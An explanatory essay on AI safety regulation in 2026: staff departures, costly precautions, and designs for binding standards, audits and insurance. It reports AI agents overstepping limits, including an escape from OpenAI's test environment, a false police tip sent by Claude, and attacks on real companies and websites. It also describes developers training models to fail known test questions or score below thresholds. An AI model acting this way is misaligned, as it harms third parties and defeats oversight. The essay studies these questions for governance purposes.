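OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

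Chan reports that the researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI models possible to monitor, and the researchers' joint letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing any material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals will discourage others from disagreeing openly.

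OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't judge between these accounts. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. OpenAI also has good reasons to protect some information, such as details of a security flaw it hasn't fixed. The dispute is about who may share what information with whom, so even a full account might not reveal any skipped safety work. By contrast, the director of marine operations whom OceanGate fired had reported visible flaws in a particular hull.

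It is unclear whether SB 53 would have protected the three. It covers staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to people in the company with the power to act, and an outside evaluator belongs to neither of these groups.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, speaking for himself, also put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called the company's culture "broken" after quitting. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

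These warnings deserve attention because people who have worked inside a company know things that outsiders don't. But satisfied employees rarely publish letters saying so, so the warnings may not represent what most employees think. Neither criticism, as reported, identifies a test that a company skipped.

### Precautions that cost something

A voluntary safety measure is better evidence of a company's intentions when the company gives up money, time or performance to adopt it, as happened with several measures in 2026.

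- **Slower training.** OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and held back a larger training run while it put new safeguards in place, according to a journalist quoted by thezvi, a newsletter on AI. Anthropic also paused some training and moved teams to security work until they had met set criteria, though neither company stopped altogether, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).
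- **No live internet.** Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitors reliably catch behaviour like the false police tip, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tests become less realistic as a result, so this measure has a safety cost as well as a commercial one.
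- **Outside evaluators.** In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI agreed to let in four outside groups, including METR, though it can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.
- **Less hacking ability.** Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in October.

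Moonshot's sacrifice was real but limited. The new model still improved on its predecessor's score of 33% by 48 points, out of a possible 57.5. Moonshot also published the model's weights in November, so others can try to train the missing skills back in.

Most of these measures followed an embarrassment. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and it cut internet access after the false tip. Companies learn from accidents this way, but publicity prompted some changes that a standard might have required earlier. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, which it lobbied against in 2025. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

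### Sorting the cases

| Case | Best description | Would an existing standard have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025 | Probable shortcut | No; none set a minimum time |
| Anthropic's dropped promise to pause | Disputed | No; SB 53 lets a company rewrite its policy |
| Safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed | No; SB 53 enforces the company's own wording |
| Open internet connection in Anthropic's tests | Honest error | Probably; NIST's guidance covers the scope of such tests |
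| Escape from OpenAI's test environment | Immature science, with weak containment | Perhaps; security standards call for several layers of defence, but can't list unknown flaws |
| Recklessness that Anthropic's audits missed | Immature science | No; nobody has a reliable test for it |
| False police tip | Honest error | Probably; a hazard analysis in the style of IEC 61508 would have considered web forms |
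| Incidents that went unnoticed for months | Possible shortcut | In part; security standards require log monitoring but were not written for AI agents |
| OpenAI's dismissals | Disputed | No; SB 53 doesn't clearly protect talking to an evaluator |

These judgements benefit from hindsight. It seems obvious that someone should have considered web forms now that an agent has misused one. But a real hazard analysis would have listed hundreds of possibilities, and engineers under pressure might have rated this one trivial, with some justification, since the tip ended up in a spam folder.

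The existing standards would have helped most with containment, where AI developers face problems other engineers have already met, and least with predicting how a model behaves. Even where the table has "probably", the standard could have helped only if the developer had followed it. NIST's advice on agreeing on targets in advance had been public for more than 17 years when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company shared a name with a fictional one.

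## Should AI developers be bound to standards now, and to what kind?

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies all called for outside checks on the most capable models, but they disagreed about who should have the final say. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a release, as the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded body overseen by the government, starting with voluntary reviews, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Under OpenAI's plan, evaluators could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. Some critics find these plans too weak, and others think binding rules would come too early or cost too much.

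### Why bind developers now?

The main argument for binding standards is that competition weakens voluntary safety work. Hassabis fears a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), and Anthropic cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. Brundage and colleagues add that a careless developer can make much the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost. A binding standard would make both pay for the same minimum of safety work.

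Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argues for binding standards that would apply to Anthropic itself. Anthropic supported state laws that require developers to publish their safety practices, but now considers them insufficient. It wants mandatory testing, published reviews by independent evaluators, protection against theft, and government power to block or deter releases that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. They could deter a large developer, while California's fines, capped at $1 million per violation, probably can't.

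Anthropic might gain commercially from such rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wants to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic already submits its models to American and British government evaluators before release, so a compulsory check would be less of a burden for it than for a rival that doesn't. This possible advantage is a good reason to examine the details of Anthropic's proposal, but it doesn't refute the argument about competition, which people with no stake in the company also make.

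A binding minimum standard protects careful firms only if it covers the safety work that competition pushes firms to cut. If a law requires an outside evaluation but sets no minimum time for it, a developer in a hurry can still give the evaluator only a week.

Supporters also warn against waiting. Amodei complained of "a slow and rickety policy apparatus" in an essay quoted by Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, the tasks would become about 23 times longer in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect. The same figure also supports the other side, since any test that regulators write today will become outdated just as quickly.

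### Does anyone know what to require?

Engineers in other industries derive the requirements for their product from obligations in existing regulations and standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that frontier AI has no such starting point. A car engineer who grades a braking hazard ASIL D can look up the requirement that the design catch or make harmless at least 99% of single hardware faults. There is no comparable requirement for the risk that a chatbot will help someone make a virus, so the developer has to invent a target and then argue that it has met it.

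Developers and researchers haven't agreed on which dangers to count. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned a slightly wrong goal. One influential definition covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars, which leaves out the psychological harm a flattering chatbot might do to its users.

Tests may also measure the wrong thing. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes what it sees as a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. The paper is about AI research, but tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon have a similar problem. An examiner can mark a virology quiz in seconds, but can't easily find out whether a model would help a novice complete months of laboratory work.

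These objections are strong against a numerical pass mark for catastrophic risk but weaker against other duties. Regulators rely on DO-178C for aircraft software, even though meeting all its objectives doesn't establish a failure rate. An inspector could check whether an AI developer sealed its test environments, kept logs and gave outside evaluators two months, and nobody would have to measure a dangerous capability first.

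Early rules might also entrench weak methods. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn the arguments in AI safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case has to change with the system. Hassabis tries to avoid this problem in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The reviews he proposes would become compulsory only after the tests had proved "effective and robust", and the testers would update the tests perhaps every quarter.

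Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio understands the practical case for a voluntary start but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. Hassabis gives no date for that change and doesn't define "robust". Without either, the voluntary phase could last indefinitely, and companies that dislike the tests would have a reason to keep finding fault with them.

### Small firms, foreign rivals and other defences

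While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Rights and Technological Development* of EU "hyper-regulation" with "massive rules on practically everything". A start-up making medical AI, for example, would have to follow the AI Act, the medical device rules and data protection law, whose demands might conflict. She thought Europe's data protection law had already held back a great deal of innovation while leaving gaps in people's rights, and that the AI Act could likewise do a lot of harm to innovation while giving people little protection.

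Raposo also called a legal framework for AI an absolute need, so she was objecting to the Act's breadth and detail. The EU has since postponed its high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready, which gives some support to her doubts about the Act's ambition. But she made a prediction and didn't estimate the costs. Her argument also applies less to a law that covers only a few frontier developers.

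Compliance tends to favour large firms because much of its cost is fixed. Suppose a testing programme costs $20 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion a year, 4% for one that brings in $500 million, and 40% for a start-up that brings in $50 million.

Anthropic's proposed rules would exempt small start-ups. They cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Hassabis would instead cover any organisation whose model reaches certain benchmark scores. His approach would cover a small company with a dangerous model, which Anthropic's could miss, but it would also burden such a company most.

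Raposo expected AI research and business in Europe to suffer, which would leave more room for developers elsewhere. This concern is most serious for rules that slow development at home, since Gan's model suggests that such limits lose most of their benefit when only some developers adopt them. Foreign developers do, however, have to meet a condition of sale, and Hassabis's framework could apply to frontier models from any country. But Kahn notes that a government could still build a dangerous model for its own military and never sell it in the United States. A ban on sales would also achieve little once a foreign developer had published a model's weights for anyone to download.

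Kapoor and colleagues would put more of the safety effort outside AI companies. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour many kinds of defence and consider society's resilience the most neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why tests can't cover every condition in which people will use a model. For example, a supplier and a fraudster could both ask a model to write an urgent email about an unpaid invoice, and the model can't distinguish between them. The recipient's bank is better placed to stop the fraud.

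A government can pursue resilience and binding standards together. Anthropic's framework includes both, with resilience measures such as screening orders for synthetic genes and monitoring for new outbreaks. However, Anthropic concedes that resilience measures are less developed for AI systems that escape their developers' control. Rules for developers matter more against that danger because society has fewer other defences ready.

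### One check under seven designs

Suppose lawmakers want someone outside the company to check, before release, whether a new model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes two common ways to gather evidence. One is a relative assessment, in which testers compare the new model with an earlier one that the developer considered safe enough to release. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology tests, they infer that its risk is lower too. This method is quick, but it can't clear a model that scores higher, as a developer's most capable new model usually will.

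In a bottleneck assessment, testers check whether a model has skills that experts think most would-be attackers lack, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. This works for more capable models too, but only if the experts have picked the right skills.

The result also depends on how hard the testers try. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

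1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

So whoever sets the number of attempts partly decides whether the model looks dangerous. The choice of design determines who that is.

| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | How soon it can be revised | Shortcut still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | Whoever sets the pass mark | The score on set questions | When rule-makers next meet, often years | Train the model to get those questions wrong |
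| Process rule | The developer, within the required steps | Records that an outsider ran a check | Methods at any time; the required steps slowly | Give the outsider little time |
| Safety case | A reviewer who accepts or rejects the argument | The developer's argument and supporting data | With each new model | Leave out awkward evidence |
| Independent audit | The auditor | Private records, interviews and tests | With each audit | Hire a lenient auditor or narrow the audit's scope |
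| Release approval | A government agency | Evaluators' results and the developer's file | Case by case, within the statute | Use the model inside the company first |
| Industry-funded body | The body, under government oversight | Its own tests, some of them secret | Perhaps quarterly | Lobby for easier tests |
| Insurance or liability | An insurer beforehand, or a court afterwards | Underwriting tests, or proof of harm | At renewal, or with each court ruling | Buy little cover and leave others with the rest of the loss |

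A fixed test is the cheapest standard to enforce, but probably also the easiest to game. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them incorrectly without removing the underlying knowledge. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but somebody has to write new ones whenever the old ones leak.

A process rule doesn't fix the test questions in advance. It might require only that a qualified outsider test the model for a set number of weeks and report in writing. The set period matters because, according to one tester, some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months of testing. But an inspector who sees that the developer followed every step still doesn't know whether the model is safe.

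### What a safety case for a model would need

A safety case could use everything a developer knows about its model, not just a test score. Feakins and colleagues think that most proposals for frontier AI fail to use this knowledge, because they rely on testers finding nothing wrong with a finished model. In aerospace, the argument that an engine is safe to fly is based on decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of it.

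In the virus example, a fuller case would begin before training. The developer would explain:

- what it did about dangerous biology in the training data
- how later training taught the model to refuse dangerous requests
- what safeguards surround the finished product
- how it will watch for misuse after release

Somebody in the company would then have to accept the remaining risk. British safety law generally requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they may stop when a further precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest this principle for frontier AI, because the severity of an existential catastrophe would otherwise seem infinite and outweigh everything else in the assessment. But the principle helps only if somebody puts a finite value on the catastrophe, because no cost would be grossly disproportionate to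 an infinite loss.

A safety case can also become a formality, as the Nimrod's did, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Some AI researchers have suggested that reviewers should also read a "risk case", an argument that the model is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But the ministry was considering them as a replacement for safety cases, so its decision is weak evidence against using both. A risk case would at least give reviewers some evidence against the safety case to ask about.

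### Approval comes too late for some dangers

Release approval is the strongest form of the check, because the model stays off the market until the agency is satisfied. Anthropic proposes a narrower power to block or deter dangerous releases, with safeguards against misuse. Axios reports that Amodei wants this power in place from the first day, but Anthropic's summary says policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. An agency would need time to prepare anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that most of what OpenAI's plan depends on, including defined thresholds and institutions to assess models, doesn't exist yet. An agency with the power to block releases would need much the same things.

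A check before release also misses harm that a model does while its developer is still working on it. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the summer's attacks on Hugging Face and government websites happened during the companies' own research and testing. They want legal rules for the development process itself. Lawmakers could require the virus check before a company uses the model internally, as the SAFE AI Act would, or add rules about sealing test environments. If the check came earlier, evaluators would have to repeat some of their work, since developers change a model many times before release.

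### The Hassabis proposal

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Both plans are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it.

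The new body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. Its developer would share the model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the model for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. At first it would consult the developers when designing the tests. Later it would write its own and keep some secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

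Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. If Gan's model is right, this coordination could matter more than the tests.

The plan won unusually broad support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, as Kahn reports, and even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes tech regulation, saw merit in it. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. The White House accord that companies signed in September left each company to hire its own auditor.

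Thirty days may be too short, since some of GPT-4's capabilities took two months to find. A developer could also tune its model to score just below the benchmark thresholds to avoid the review. Hassabis expects companies to want the prestige of the frontier label. That may be true while review is voluntary, but it may be less true once a failed test can keep a product off the market.

FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises firms in securities lawsuits, so it isn't neutral, but it worked from public records.

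An AI body might depend on its members even more than FINRA does. More than 3,000 firms fund FINRA, so it can upset one of them without putting its budget at risk. If five developers funded an AI body equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. A compulsory levy would stop a company from withholding its share in a dispute, and government approval of the tests would make it harder for the developers to jointly weaken them.

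### Standards written by insurers

American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, as Trout and colleagues recount. An AI insurer could likewise offer cheaper cover to companies that pass an audit against a standard, or refuse to cover those that don't.

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but AI changes too quickly for that to work well. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers instead test the systems themselves, much as cyber insurers can use simulated break-ins. An insurer could then update its requirements whenever a policy is renewed. Trout and colleagues think cover worth billions of dollars per company is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards.

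That might work for a company whose AI agent gives customers the wrong refund. It would do little for the virus check, because the possible damage far exceeds the developer's insurance cover. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that does $100 billion of damage, and its developer has $2 billion of cover. A precaution that halves the risk prevents $50 million of expected damage a year, but it reduces the insurer's expected payout by only $1 million, so the insurer has no reason to cut the premium by more than that. If the precaution costs $10 million a year, the developer loses money by taking it, even though it prevents five times that amount in expected damage.

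Insurers also risk thousands of policyholders claiming at once because of a single defect, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at these suppliers for now. For the worst disasters, they suggest alternatives such as government cover or a fund that frontier developers own jointly. The advice to exclude these losses is more credible because Trout, the lead author, works for an AI insurance company, which would gain from selling more cover.

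### Who audits the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. For both tasks, auditors need deep access to private information, such as training records, and the chance to interview staff. In the virus example, an auditor could find out how many attempts the developer's testers gave the model, whether they left a bad result out of the published report, and whether a manager cut the work short. The audit would also cover models that the developer uses only internally, which an ordinary release check can miss.

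There is some evidence that outside testing helps. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government evaluators have found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. The developers had either missed these problems or left them alone, but the finding doesn't show how much the evaluators missed. The proposal also doesn't solve the problem Feakins and colleagues identify. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against, and that companies need strong incentives to meet them.

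Voluntary audits also miss the companies that most need auditing, because careful companies pay for them while those with the weakest safety practices stay away.

Many of the people making this case have an interest in it. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and of UL Solutions, a commercial testing company. More auditing could bring these organisations work, income or influence. They also know better than most people what access an evaluator needs, so their advice on that deserves more weight than their view of how much auditing there should be.

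Developers usually pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor will lose a client's fee, F, if it reports a serious problem. If it hides the problem, an overseer may discover this with probability p and take away its accreditation, which costs it all its revenue, R. Honesty pays when

pR > F, so p > F/R

An auditor that earns $3 million from one client and $20 million from others will report honestly if the chance of a false report being discovered is above 3/23, or 13%. If it earns only $2 million from others, the chance has to be above 60%. A specialist auditor is likely to be closer to the second case, because there are only a few frontier developers.

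Brundage and colleagues propose an overseer modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish them for poor work. In its 2023 inspections, it found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in about 46% of the audits it examined. It chooses many of those audits because they look risky, so the typical audit is probably better. Even so, inspectors find a lot of inadequate work in a profession that has detailed standards and a century of practice.

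The AI version would be a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods before people move between developers and audit firms, and urgent research into other ways of paying for audits. One option is for the overseer to choose each developer's auditor and pay the auditor from a levy on all developers, so that the developer has no fee to withhold. But the overseer would need enough technical staff to recognise a bad audit, and would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts that developers and auditors want to hire.
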